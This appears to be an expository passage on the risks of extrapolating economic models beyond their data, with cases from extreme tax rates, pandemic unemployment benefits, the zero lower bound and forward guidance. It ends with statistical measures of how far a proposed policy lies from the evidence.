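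In Sweden, combined rates could exceed 100 percent. The children's author Astrid Lindgren wrote a satirical story in 1976 after working out that her marginal rate was 102 percent. She was self-employed and owed social contributions on top of income tax. At such a rate, the share kept is negative and the constant curve in the three-curve example has no value. Basic theory predicts that nobody would report another krona of income, but an author keeps receiving royalties on books she wrote years earlier, whatever the tax.

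There is no elasticity estimate for the few people in Lindgren's position. Sören Blomquist and Håkan Selin estimated elasticities for a wider population over the period 1981 to 1991, which ended with a large cut in Sweden's top rates. They found about 0.2 for married men and about 1 or more for married women. A simulator that uses one elasticity for everybody would miss this difference. Some wealthy Swedes also left, including Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, but a rate of emigration can't be estimated from a handful of famous cases.

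### France's 75 percent levy

France provides better data on a smaller rise. François Hollande promised in his presidential campaign to tax pay above €1 million at 75 percent. The Constitutional Council struck down the first version, according to Assemblée nationale records. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on legal questions, then said that the constitution ruled out combined marginal rates above 66 percent, LégiFiscal reported. The government kept the tax but charged it to employers.

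In its final form, France's "75 percent tax" was a 50 percent levy on the part of an employee's gross pay above €1 million, capped at 5 percent of the firm's turnover and applied only to pay in 2013 and 2014 (IPP, *Taxe exceptionnelle de solidarité sur les hautes rémunérations versées par les entreprises*). Malka Guillot (2019) estimates in *Who Paid the French 75% Tax on Millionaires?* that it raised the marginal rate from 64 to 74 percent.

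A 50 percent levy on gross salary can raise the share of labor cost taken by the tax system by only about ten percentage points. Suppose a firm pays 40 in contributions on each 100 of gross salary, and the employee keeps 50.4 of the total cost of 140. The tax system takes 64 percent. The levy raises the cost to 190, but the employee still keeps 50.4, so the share taken rises to 73.5 percent.

About 400 employers paid the levy each year, for about 1,000 employees. Guillot found an elasticity of 0.3, which she attributes entirely to tax planning, as employees moved pay out of the two taxed years. That elasticity implies that pay falls about 9 percent for someone whose after-tax share drops from 36 to 26 percent. She found no migration and no shifting into other kinds of income. The seminar paper *Tax Incidence among the Working Superrich*, however, reports suggestive evidence that top executives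 avoided the tax through untaxed forms of pay.

It is also unclear how much of the burden employers bore. The conference version of Guillot's study puts their share at 80 percent, while the journal-archive version puts it at 55 percent at first. In the journal-archive version, the levy did not affect footballers, while chief executives bore half of its cost. A simulator in which all high earners bargain the same way would not reproduce this difference between the two groups.

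The levy raised less than the government had expected. Eckert estimated in *Amendement N° I-241*, a parliamentary document on the 2014 budget, that it would raise €310 million a year before any effect on other taxes. Hindle (2015), citing the Guardian, reports in *Liberte, equalite et émigration* that it raised €260 million for 2013 and €160 million for 2014. The shortfall may reflect tax planning or a wrong estimate of the number of highly paid employees.

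A permanent tax would change how people respond. Shifting a bonus by a year is easy when everyone knows the tax will end, just as Lucas's firms would rush to buy machines during a temporary credit. A permanent tax removes that option but makes moving abroad more worthwhile. *Tax Incidence among the Working Superrich* concludes that a permanent levy would have raised revenue if the short-term findings also held in the long term. A study of taxes on capital and wealth by CAE (2025), a French government advisory council, finds that emigration has had limited economic effects, though people may respond differently to a levy on salaries.

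American executives are an even clearer case of people changing when they take income in response to a tax change. President Clinton proposed higher top rates in late 1992, and they took effect in 1993. Many executives cashed in stock options before the change, so their reported incomes fell sharply the year after. Goolsbee found that the elasticity of taxable income was above 1 in the short run, but one-third or less after a year. About 10,000 executives may account for as much as 20 percent of the fall in wages and salaries among the top million taxpayers, and a single person for more than 2 percent. A simulator calibrated only on 1992 and 1993 would treat this one-time shift in timing as a lasting loss of income.

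### The elasticity as a policy outcome

The same tax rate can therefore produce a large or a small response depending on what else the law allows. Joel Slemrod and Wojciech Kopczuk concluded that the government partly chooses the elasticity of taxable income, because it decides which income to tax and how strictly to enforce the rules. Goolsbee cites their work as a reason to expect different elasticities in different decades.

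Suppose that real changes in work contribute 0.1 to the elasticity and that moving income into an untaxed form contributes another 0.4, for a total of 0.5. The revenue-maximizing flat rate is then 67 percent. If the government taxes the second form as well, or checks it closely enough to stop the shifting, the elasticity falls to 0.1 and the revenue-maximizing rate rises to 91 percent, even though people's preferences haven't changed. But inspections cost money, and a government has to weigh that cost against the extra revenue it can collect from a less elastic tax base.

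Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (2024), in *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities*, found that the French wealth tax base became more elastic after a reform reduced the information that people below a certain wealth had to report. The yearly growth of these people's reported wealth fell by 0.5 percentage points. Wealth that taxpayers declared themselves responded sharply, but incomes that banks and employers reported for them did not, which points to evasion.

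The simulator therefore cannot treat the elasticity as a fixed number. An elasticity calibrated in a country with many loopholes will lead the planner to recommend too low a rate for a country that closes them. A planner that uses an elasticity from a strictly enforced tax will overestimate the revenue from the same rate where enforcement is weaker. A better simulator would let the planner choose the tax base and enforcement budget along with the rates, but it would need data on how each of them changes behaviour. Historical episodes rarely provide this because governments often changed several at once, as in 1935.

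### When unemployment paid more than work

Extreme benefits, like extreme taxes, test a model's extrapolation. From April to the end of July 2020, the US government added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which normally replace around half of a worker's pay. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that 76 percent of workers eligible for regular benefits could receive more than they had earned, and that the median worker's benefits came to 145 percent of lost pay. Like the tax rates, these figures were statutory, and overloaded state offices paid many people late.

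Economists had long estimated how benefits affect the length of unemployment, but from much smaller changes in benefits. Suppose an earlier study had found that a 10 percent increase in benefits lengthens unemployment by about 5 percent, an elasticity of 0.5. A worker who had earned $600 a week and would normally draw $300 now received $900. If the elasticity stayed constant, tripling the benefit would lengthen unemployment by 73 percent. A model that compares only this week's benefit with this week's wage predicts that the worker would never accept a job at the old wage, because taking it means losing $300 a week.

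Ganong and Noel, with three other economists, used bank account records to see how job-finding changed when the $600 supplement ended and when a $300 supplement began in January 2021. They also compared workers whose benefits rose by different proportions, since a flat payment is a larger percentage increase for people on low pay. The supplements slowed the return to work, but by much less than the earlier estimates implied.

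The extrapolation exaggerated the response here. One probable reason is that the supplement was temporary while a job can last. Suppose the worker in the example gets an offer eight weeks before the supplement ends. Refusing it brings in 8 × $300 = $2,400 more before then. Each week without work after that costs $300, so refusing loses money overall if the worker then needs more than eight weeks to find another job. Few firms were hiring in 2020, which made a long search more likely and meant that looking harder for work would have helped less than in normal times.

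So the result doesn't show that permanent benefits of 145 percent would have little effect. If a planner added the 2020 data to its calibration and then proposed making such benefits permanent, the data would include payments of that size but not in that setting. A similar problem arises with a long-lasting tax that the data cover for only two years.

### What the episodes can test

A modeller can use these episodes as a harder version of a holdout test. The modeller would give the simulator the historical rates, the rules about what counted as income and the incomes before the reform, leave its behavioural parameters unchanged, and compare its predictions for the following years with the records. The modeller can then report the size and direction of the error before running the planner. A simulator that predicts a near-tripling of top incomes after the 1964 tax cut has a serious fault,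 whether in its workers' preferences or in its lack of tax shelters.

Curves with similar predictions for a past episode are harder to tell apart. In 1932 the amount the top US group kept of an extra dollar fell from 75 cents to about 42 cents. The fading, constant and growing curves from the three-curve example predict that this change would reduce income by 12, 14 and 16 percent, and the fourth curve predicts 18 percent. Two standard errors on either side of Goolsbee's estimate give a range of about 2 to 22 percent. All four predictions fall within that range, although the curves' predictions for an 80 percent tax differ widely.

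More data from the period would help only a little, because so few people paid the highest rates. Goolsbee's top group in 1948 contained 564 returns, so a few wealthy people having unusual years can change the group's average. He also left out the tax increases of the two world wars, which were among the largest in US history, because too much else was changing for him to isolate their effect. Governments tend to adopt extreme rates in wars and depressions, so the effects of the most informative changes are often the hardest to measure.

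Data from old episodes also don't show responses that were impractical at the time. A taxpayer in 1952 could buy municipal bonds or take income as capital gains, but could not run a business from another country over the internet. Someone who can do that today may find it far easier to leave than anyone in Goolsbee's data did. Tax authorities also have new tools, including automatic reports from foreign banks, so it is unclear whether taxpayers now respond more or less to high rates than they did then.

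## Macroeconomic models at the zero lower bound on interest rates

The federal funds rate is the overnight rate at which US banks lend to each other, and the Federal Reserve's main policy tool. In December 2008 the Fed cut it to almost zero, where it stayed for seven years. This took the entire US economy outside the range the Fed's models were calibrated on. From 1960 to 2007 the rate's monthly average had never fallen much below 1 percent, so the data behind the models contained no comparable period.

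Economists knew that interest rates had a lower limit, called the zero lower bound. Cash pays no interest, so people should prefer it to any deposit or bond with a negative interest rate. Like the tax arrangement with a fixed cost, the bound made no difference in the years used for calibration, so a model could fit those years just as well without it.

Many models left out the zero lower bound. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, notes that most of the DSGE models that central banks use for forecasting and policy analysis are linearized. Linearization replaces a model's curved equations with straight-line approximations around the economy's normal state, which makes a large model much faster to solve. If a linearized model lowers the interest rate by 1.5 percentage points for each point that inflation falls, it keeps doing so even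 after the rate drops below zero.

### From a demand shock to a stuck interest rate

Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the nominal rate (the one banks quote) minus expected inflation. In normal times central banks roughly follow a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the nominal rate from inflation and output. When inflation falls by one percentage point, the rule lowers the nominal rate by more than one point, so the real rate falls and people spend more.

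At zero this stops working. The following numbers come from the equations and parameter values in the simplest model of Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2011), in *When Is the Government Spending Multiplier Large?*, for a shock that lasts five quarters on average:

1. Households suddenly want to save more. To keep them spending as before, the real rate would have to fall from 4 percent a year to −2 percent.
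2. The central bank cuts the nominal rate to zero and can go no further. With no inflation expected, the real rate is zero, two points too high.
3. Households put off spending, and output falls by about 2 percent.
4. Weak demand lowers firms' costs, and prices start to fall by about 2 percent a year.
5. Households expect prices to keep falling while the shock lasts. This raises the real rate by 1.6 points, and output falls by another 1.6 percent.
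6. The lower output makes prices fall faster, and the cycle repeats. Each round is about 81 percent as large as the one before, so the rounds add up to a fall in output of about 10 percent, with prices falling by about 10 percent a year.

Without the bound, the same shock in the same model would lower the nominal rate to −1.3 percent, and output would fall by 3.5 percent. Holding the rate only 1.3 points higher, at zero, therefore makes the recession three times as deep.

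### What models predicted before 2008

Some economists did include the bound. Reifschneider and Williams (1999), in *Three Lessons for Monetary Policy in a Low Inflation Era*, added it to FRB/US, the Fed's large model of the American economy, and simulated thousands of years of random shocks similar to those of 1966 to 1995. They acknowledged that the simulated conditions were quite unlike those of the previous 40 years. In the simulations the Fed followed a Taylor rule and aimed for a chosen rate of inflation:

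| Inflation target | Share of time at zero | Average length of a spell |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 6 quarters |
| 1% | 9% | 5 quarters |
| 2% | 5% | 4 quarters |
| 3% | 1% | 3 quarters |
| 4% | under 1% | 2 quarters |

With a 2 percent target, the Fed's policy rate would therefore reach zero about once every 20 years and stay there for a year on average. The spell that began in December 2008 lasted 28 quarters. If spells averaged four quarters and the chance of leaving zero were the same in every quarter, about one in 2,400 would last that long. The rate returned to zero in March 2020 and stayed there for two years, so it was at zero for about two thirds of the time between December 2008 and March 2022.

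To stop simulated economies from collapsing, Reifschneider and Williams also assumed that people would expect a government rescue if they foresaw interest rates staying at zero for seven years. With a 2 percent inflation target, the simulations needed this rescue about once in a thousand years.

Chung, Laforte and colleagues (2011), in *Have We Underestimated the Likelihood and Severity of Zero Lower Bound Events?*, used six models to address the same question, starting from conditions at the end of 2007. The first three models in the table are structural, and the rest are statistical models that impose less theory. The first three columns of figures use data up to 2007, and the last adds data up to mid-2010. Every figure is the chance of the event by the end of 2012.

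| Model | At zero at least once | Four quarters in a row | Eight quarters in a row | Eight in a row, with later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRB/US | 3% | 1% | under 1% | 1% |
| EDO (Fed DSGE model) | 10% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Smets–Wouters (DSGE) | 19% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Laubach–Williams | 9% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Drifting coefficients | 9% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Changing volatility | 29% | 12% | 3% | 5% |

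The actual interest rate was at zero for 16 quarters, from early 2009 to the end of 2012. Even with data that included the worst of the crisis, the estimated chance of an eight-quarter spell at zero was no more than 5 percent in any of the models.

Chung and colleagues give three reasons why models had underestimated the risk of interest rates reaching zero and staying there. First, researchers had treated the models' parameters as known. Allowing for uncertainty about them raised the chance of an eight-quarter spell at zero in the Laubach–Williams model from 1 to 5 percent. Second, many researchers had relied on data from the Great Moderation, the unusually calm period from the mid-1980s to 2007. When shocks were drawn only from those years, the chance of rates ever reaching zero was 1 or 2 percent in the three structural models. Third, the simulated economy in the DSGE models recovers too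 quickly from shocks for rates to remain at zero for long.

The structural models also assumed a constant equilibrium real rate, the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. Reifschneider and Williams set it at 2.5 percent, roughly its average since 1960, and noted that it might drift. How often rates reach zero depends only on the sum of this rate and the inflation target, so an equilibrium rate of 0.5 percent with a 2 percent target gives the results in the first row of their table, with rates at zero 14 percent of the time and spells of six quarters. The wrong constant therefore explains part of the error, but not a spell of 28 quarters. Kiley and Roberts later studied these spells again in *Monetary Policy in a Low Interest Rate World* because estimates of the long-run real rate had fallen well below its past average, which could make them more frequent and more costly.

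Chung and colleagues acknowledge that one long spell at zero could be bad luck. But Japanese interest rates had been near zero for most of the time since the 1990s, and the return of US rates to zero in 2020 makes bad luck a weaker explanation.

The Fed responded with another policy that it had hardly any experience of, buying trillions of dollars of long-term bonds. Chung and colleagues estimated the effect by treating the purchases as a cut in the federal funds rate, much as Todd and Wolpin treated a school subsidy as a lower child wage. Studies of the first purchases suggested that they had lowered long-term interest rates by about half a percentage point. From 1987 to 2007, long-term rates had typically fallen by a quarter of a point when the federal funds rate was cut by one point, so the purchases were equivalent to a cut of about two points. This method assumes that a fall in long-term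 rates has the same effect whatever causes it, and there is no way to check this for bond purchases on that scale using data from before 2008.

### Government spending at the bound

The spending multiplier is the amount by which output rises when the government spends one more unit. In the simple model of Christiano and colleagues, it is 1.05 when the central bank follows a Taylor rule and 3.7 when the nominal rate is stuck at zero. Government spending reverses the cycle described above by raising demand and slowing the fall in prices, which lowers the real rate and leads households to spend more.

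The government spending multiplier is very sensitive to how long people expect the shock to last. If they expect it to last four quarters instead of five, the model's formula gives a multiplier of about 1.8. In a larger and more realistic model, the multiplier is generally below 1 under a Taylor rule. If the nominal rate stays constant during three years of extra spending, the multiplier is about 1.6 at first and 2.3 at its peak.

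Christiano and colleagues turned to models partly because they doubted that data could settle how large the government spending multiplier is at the zero bound. Evidence from normal times doesn't apply, and at the bound governments spend more precisely because output has fallen. They imagined a government that spends just enough to keep output constant. A researcher who compared spending with output would find no relation and wrongly conclude that the multiplier is zero.

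The figure of 3.7 comes from a linearized model, and it describes an economy in which output has fallen by 10 percent and prices are falling by 10 percent a year. Both are far from the point around which the modellers linearized. Suppose that changing prices uses up a share of output equal to 83 times the square of quarterly inflation, which is roughly what the price stickiness in this example implies. When prices change by 2 percent a year, the cost is 0.2 percent of output. At 10 percent a year, it is more than 5 percent. A linear approximation around zero inflation puts the cost at zero in both cases, because it treats the square of inflation as negligible.

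Lena Boneva, Anton Braun and Yuichiro Waki solved a similar model without linearizing it. For a wide range of realistic parameter values, the government spending multiplier at the zero lower bound was above 2 in the linearized version and about 1 in the nonlinear version. One reason is the cost of changing prices. Government spending slows deflation, so firms use up less output on price changes, and total production rises by less than in the linearized version. Some effects also differed in direction. A cut in labour taxes reduced hours of work in the linearized version but often increased them in the nonlinear one.

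Jesper Lindé and Mathias Trabandt reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms become less willing to cut prices as a recession deepens. The linearized version leaves this out, so it exaggerates both the deflation and the benefit of stopping it. The difference is small when interest rates are at zero only briefly, but large when they stay there for a long time. US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell only to about 1 percent in 2010, which fits their account better than the simple model's 10 percent deflation.

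Linearization explains only part of the disagreement over the spending multiplier. Wieland, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that earlier studies reached different conclusions because they changed the zero-bound scenario and the spending plan at the same time. The original nonlinear equations can also have several solutions when the interest rate is zero, each with expectations that turn out to be correct. The multiplier is very large in some of these solutions and small or even negative in others. Defenders of the large multiplier reply that only one solution would survive if people had to learn what to expect, and that its multiplier is large.

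Historical data suggest a moderate multiplier. Valerie Ramey and Sarah Zubairy used more than a century of US data and found multipliers below 1 in most periods. Their results for years when interest rates were near zero were mixed, with a few estimates as high as 1.5. *Are Negative Supply Shocks Expansionary at the Zero Lower Bound?* (2019) tested the mechanism behind the large multiplier. If higher expected inflation stimulates spending when interest rates are at zero, a disaster that temporarily raises prices should raise output. Oil supply shocks and Japan's 2011 earthquake did lower real interest rates, but output fell. This is evidence against the simple model itself, and solving the model more accurately would not fix the problem.

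### Promises of low rates

A central bank that cannot cut today's rate can promise to keep future rates low. Central bankers call this forward guidance. In August 2011, for example, the Fed announced that it expected to keep rates exceptionally low at least until mid-2013. Linearized models predict that such promises are enormously powerful. The basic version has two equations, with everything measured in percent per quarter:

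output today = output next quarter + cut in the nominal rate + inflation next quarter

inflation today = 0.99 × inflation next quarter + 0.03 × output today

A cut of one point a year is 0.25 a quarter. Suppose that people fully believe the promise and that the economy returns to normal when it ends. Working backwards from the last quarter gives the immediate effects of a one-point cut:

| Length of the promise | Rise in output today | Rise in annual inflation today |
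|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1% | 0.3 points |
| 2 years | 2.7% | 1.3 points |
| 3 years | 5.6% | 3.3 points |
| 5 years | 22% | 15 points |

Each additional quarter of promised low rates has a larger effect than the last, because it raises inflation in all the quarters before it and so lowers the real rate throughout. A planner that uses this model would conclude that a long promise could cure any recession with almost no downside.

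Harrison reports even larger effects. Carlstrom and colleagues found that in a common version of the model, cutting interest rates by four percentage points for two years immediately raises annual inflation by about 50 percentage points. In some larger models, a promise of low rates lowers output and inflation. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson named the problem the forward guidance puzzle. They compared their simulations with the bond market and found long-term rates fell somewhat more in the model than they did on the days of the Fed's major announcements.

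The puzzle arises mainly because the model's households believe the promise completely, know how it will affect everyone else, and can borrow against income many years ahead. In a model by Alisdair McKay, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, households fear losing income and cannot borrow freely, so they react much less to interest rates far in the future. Harrison describes another study in which even a little doubt about the promise greatly weakens its effect. He proposes trusting a simulated promise only if it is modest, meaning close enough to past policy that people wouldn't revise their beliefs about how the central bank behaves.

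Reifschneider and Williams had assumed similar foresight and complete trust in the central bank because they expected behaviour to change once the bound took effect. Including households that work out the consequences for themselves made the model less vulnerable to the Lucas critique. But the assumption that people adjust their expectations perfectly is also an extrapolation, and the data from normal times had hardly tested it.

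### Rates below zero

The lower bound on interest rates turned out to be slightly below the zero that most models had assumed. Denmark's central bank set a negative rate in 2012. The European Central Bank followed in 2014, Switzerland and Sweden soon afterwards, and Japan in 2016. Rates reached −0.75 percent in Switzerland and Denmark and −0.5 percent in the euro area, and there was no general rush into cash.

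Holding cash also costs money. Someone with 10 million francs in a Swiss account at −0.75 percent would lose 75,000 francs a year, but to avoid that they would have to pay for a vault, guards and insurance, and they could not easily use banknotes for large payments. Banks also mostly did not charge ordinary depositors negative rates, and several central banks exempted part of the banks' own reserves from them. Holding cash is therefore another response with a fixed cost, which people did not pay at −0.75 percent but might at −2 percent.

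Chung and colleagues calculated that without the bound, the best policy for the Fed would have been a rate more than four points below zero by mid-2010. Central banks have so far gone less than a fifth of that far below zero. Cuts below zero may also work less well than ordinary cuts. Gauti Eggertsson and colleagues found that Swedish banks passed on much less of each cut to borrowers once deposit rates had reached zero and could not fall further.

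### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

After years of unexpectedly low interest rates, inflation rose well above central banks' forecasts. In December 2020 the median forecast of the Fed's policymakers put inflation in 2021 at 1.8 percent, and a year later they forecast 2.6 percent for 2022. Inflation was above 5 percent in both years, and consumer prices in June 2022 were 9.1 percent higher than a year earlier. The European Central Bank forecast 3.2 percent for 2022, but inflation was 8.4 percent.

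Most forecasting models contain a Phillips curve, which relates inflation to the economy's spare capacity. In data from the 1990s to 2019, the curve was almost flat. If inflation rises by 0.2 points for each point that unemployment falls below normal, unemployment one point below normal explains almost none of a nine percent inflation rate.

Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argue that the Phillips curve bends: when there are more vacancies than unemployed people, firms compete for workers and inflation rises steeply. In early 2022 there were almost two vacancies for each unemployed American, a higher ratio than at any time in the decades of data that produced the flat estimates. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attribute most of the initial surge in inflation to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods, with tight labour markets becoming important only later. On their account,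 most of the early forecast error came from shocks that no forecaster could have fully foreseen, such as the war in Ukraine, which began after the forecasts for 2022 were made.

Inflation then fell to about 3 percent by mid-2023 while unemployment hardly rose. With a straight, flat curve, that would have required a deep recession. Either a bent curve or energy prices and shortages that eased by themselves could explain the fall without one, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Lindé and Trabandt, with Martín Harding, supported the bent curve by using the same kind of price-setting to explain both why inflation fell so little after 2008 and why it rose so much after 2020. A curve that bends upwards is flat in a slump and steep in a boom, so a straight line fitted to the moderate years in between predicts too large a fall in a slump and too small a rise in a boom.

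### Which repair fits which error

Linearization error is the easiest error to find because the check requires no data. A modeller can put the output and inflation predicted by the linear solution into the original equations and see whether the equations still hold. In the simple model, they would fail badly at 10 percent deflation. A planner could run this check on every policy it considers and switch to the slower exact solution whenever the error is large.

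Finding a constraint that a model lacks requires looking outside the model. Nobody could have found the zero lower bound in data from 1960 to 2007, but anyone who asked what savers would do at an interest rate of −3 percent would have realized that they could hold cash instead. The exact position of the bound can still be learned only from experience, as negative interest rates showed.

Assumptions about expectations are harder to correct than errors in solving a model. A more accurate solution does not resolve the forward guidance puzzle, in which promises about future interest rates have implausibly large effects. Central banks turn to these promises because the constraint at zero limits further rate cuts. Evidence about expectations has to come from household surveys or from bond prices on days when a central bank makes an announcement. This evidence accumulates only after central banks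 start making promises, so the first country to try a policy has the least of it.

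## Measuring how far a policy lies from the evidence

A modeller can measure a policy's distance from the calibration data before anyone adopts it. The calculation usually requires only the proposed policy and a record of past policies and conditions, not the outcomes. Researchers in several fields have developed such measures, and the same policy can be close to the data on one and far from it on another.

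### The convex hull test

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proposed checking whether a case lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every observation. With one variable, the hull is the interval from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is a polygon with extreme observations at its corners. In general, a policy x lies inside the hull if some weighted average of the past observations x₁ to xₙ reproduces it exactly:

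x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

Suppose the data cover three years. The tax rate was 25 percent when the economy shrank by 2 percent, 35 percent when it grew by 1 percent, and 45 percent when it grew by 3 percent. Someone proposes a 45 percent tax for a year in which the economy shrinks by 2 percent. Both numbers occur in the data, but a weighted average of the three years can reach a 45 percent tax only by putting all its weight on the third year, when the economy grew. The proposal therefore lies outside the convex hull of the data. The test detects untried combinations as well as untried settings.

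With many variables, a hull has too many faces for a computer to list. King and Zeng instead had the computer search directly for the weights λ, which takes seconds.

They applied the test to a common question in political science, which is what would happen if autocracies became democracies and vice versa. An autocratic Poland in 1990 lies inside the hull because the data include autocracies that resembled Poland, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 lies outside. Only 28.4 percent of the 5,814 country-years they switched this way fell inside, though a regression would have returned an estimate for all of them.

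### Gower distance

The hull test gives only a yes or a no. For a graded measure, King and Zeng adapted a formula by the statistician John Gower. With K variables, the distance between a proposal x and a past observation xᵢ is

distance = (1/K) × the sum over all variables k of |x_k − x_ik| / r_k

where r_k is the range of variable k in the data. A distance of 0 means that the two are identical, and 0.3 means that they lie 30 percent of the data's width apart. In the three-year example, the proposal is 0.50 from the year with the 25 percent tax, 0.55 from the year with the 35 percent tax and 0.50 from the year with the 45 percent tax.

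King and Zeng then count the observations that lie near the proposal, which as a rule of thumb means closer than roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. That average was 0.12 in the democracy data. About a quarter of all country-years lay within 0.10 of a democratic Hungary in 1989, but almost none lay that close to a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996.

An average distance can hide one extreme value among many ordinary ones. An 80 percent tax is 1.75 range-widths above the highest rate in the three-curve example. If nine other variables exactly match a past observation with that highest rate, the policy's average distance from the observation is only 0.175. The hull test would still reject the policy, so it makes sense to use both measures.

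### Why predictions diverge with distance

King and Zeng also proved that the possible disagreement between models grows with distance from the data. Take two models that agree near the middle of the data, and suppose that neither prediction ever changes faster than a fixed rate, L₁ for one model and L₂ for the other. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so

gap between the predictions ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the data

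The actual gap can be much smaller than its upper bound. The constant and growing curves agree at a 45 percent tax. Between 45 and 80 percent, the steepest slope of log income is 1.25 on the constant curve and 4.0 on the growing curve. Over that distance of 0.35, the gap in log income can be at most 1.84, which would make one predicted income about six times the other. The actual gap at 80 percent is 0.26, or about 29 percent.

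To calculate this ceiling, a modeller has to know how steep the curves can become outside the data, where nobody has measured them. The proof also assumes that there are no sudden jumps. The taxpayer who starts using a tax arrangement at 60 percent causes such a jump, so a policy just past the edge of the data can produce a very different outcome.

### The exchange with critics

*Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (King and Zeng 2007) quotes and answers several political scientists who responded to a companion article. One of them, Philip Schrodt, argued that statisticians already had a good measure, the variance of a model's prediction error at a given point. King and Zeng replied that this variance is correct only if the model is. For example, with enough data between 25 and 45 percent, the constant curve's stated error at 80 percent would shrink almost to nothing, however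 wrong the curve was. An emulator's estimate of its own uncertainty can mislead in the same way.

Schrodt also pointed out that a case inside the hull can lie in an empty region, farther from most of the data than a case just outside the hull. King and Zeng had already acknowledged this, but they consider such regions a tiny part of the space of possible questions and use the Gower distance to find them.

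King and Zeng's answer is less reassuring for a planner restricted to the hull, because holes in the data then make up a larger share of the policies it can choose. Suppose a modeller has data on top US tax rates between 25 and 45 percent and adds one observation from 1952, when the top rate was 92 percent. An 80 percent tax now lies inside the hull, although the modeller still has no data on rates between 45 and 92 percent. King and Zeng assume that researchers remove outliers before running the test, but someone studying extreme taxes has good reason to keep the 1952 observation.

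James Morrow objected that theory can be a guide where history can't. King and Zeng agreed, but noted that few theories imply a specific formula. The choice of variables depends on theory, and it affects how far a policy lies from the data. Mexico's school subsidy lies far outside the data if a modeller treats it as a separate variable, but much of it lies inside if the modeller subtracts it from the child's wage, as Todd and Wolpin did.

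King and Zeng found that the what-if questions in Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis's study of United Nations peacekeeping after civil wars lay far from its data. They added one term to the study's model, which let the effect of a UN mission vary with the length of the war. The new model fitted about as well but led to a different conclusion. Sambanis and Doyle replied that their own model fitted better, while King and Zeng said that Sambanis and Doyle had reported only the most favourable of 14 measures of fit. Even if one model did fit slightly better, that would be weak evidence about cases far from the data.

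### Too many variables

The hull test becomes too strict as the number of variables grows. With 100 past observations and a new one from the same source, the chance that the new value of any single variable is the highest or lowest so far is 2 in 101. With 50 unrelated variables, the chance that the new observation stays within the old range on all of them is 37 percent. The hull fills only part of the box formed by those ranges, so the chance of landing inside it is lower still.

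Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that with more than about 100 variables, new data almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data, even when the model predicts them well. Being outside the hull is therefore normal with that many variables and no reason for alarm.

To check whether the convex hull test is informative, a modeller can leave out each past observation in turn and see if it falls inside the hull of the rest. If most fall outside, the test cannot distinguish an unusual policy from an ordinary one. The modeller can still compare the policy's Gower distance from the data with those of the omitted observations. Reducing the number of variables also helps. A tax schedule with seven brackets has seven rates, but two numbers describe it for a worker who responds only to the marginal and average rates on their own income. The data may not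 support this assumption about behaviour.

### Distance depends on units

King and Zeng say that their measures make no modelling assumptions, but the distances depend on whether a tax rate is entered directly or as its logarithm. Dividing by the range only removes the effect of units, such as pence or pounds.

In the three-curve example, the calibrated range is 20 percentage points wide, and an 80 percent tax lies 35 points beyond it, or 1.75 widths. A modeller could instead use the logarithm of the share kept after tax. That share falls from 0.75 to 0.55 within the range and to 0.20 at an 80 percent tax, so the distance is

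(ln 0.55 − ln 0.20) / (ln 0.75 − ln 0.55) = 1.01 / 0.31 = 3.3 widths

The table adds two more scales and compares the 80 percent tax with a 50 percent tax.

| Scale | 50% tax, widths beyond range | 80% tax, widths beyond range | Curve that is a straight line on this scale | Its predicted income change, 45% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.25 | 1.75 | Fading | −13% |
| ln(1 − τ) | 0.31 | 3.3 | Constant | −22% |
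| 1/(1 − τ) | 0.38 | 6.6 | Growing | −40% |
| 1/(1 − τ)² | 0.45 | 14.2 | Fourth | −67% |

Each response curve is a straight line when log income is plotted against one of these scales. On every curve, log income falls by 0.078 across the calibrated range and by the same amount for each further width of that range, measured on the curve's own scale. On the constant curve it falls by 3.3 × 0.078, or about 0.25, which is a 22 percent drop in income. Choosing a scale therefore amounts to choosing a response curve, and a planner that subtracts a penalty for distance would treat the same tax very differently depending on the scale.

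The scales give nearly the same distance for the 50 percent tax, so the choice of scale matters little close to the data. For distant policies, a modeller should report the distance on several scales. When there is only one variable, the result of the hull test doesn't depend on the scale, and an 80 percent tax lies outside the hull on all of them. With two or more variables, switching one of them to a logarithm can move a policy into or out of the hull.

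### Overlap and effective sample size

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new decision rule would perform from records made under an old one. If the new rule would have made a recorded decision more often than the old rule did, that record gets extra weight:

weight = probability of the decision under the new rule / probability under the old rule

The method requires overlap, meaning that in every situation the old rule must have had some chance of making each decision that the new rule might make. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an estimate of the same precision:

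effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose a tax office has 1,000 records and its old rule chose a 45 percent rate at random 1 percent of the time. To evaluate a new rule that always chooses 45 percent, the office would give ten records a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 0. The effective sample size is 1,000² / (10 × 100²), or 10. If the new rule instead chooses 45 percent half the time and otherwise follows the old rule, the effective sample size is about 39.

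A low effective sample size indicates thin evidence, but the effective sample size can be high even when the data contain no examples of some of the new rule's choices. Suppose the new rule chooses an 80 percent rate half the time and otherwise follows the old rule. If none of the 1,000 records has an 80 percent rate, every record gets a weight of 0.5, and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 when there is overlap but is 0.5 here, because half of the new rule's decisions have no counterpart in the data.

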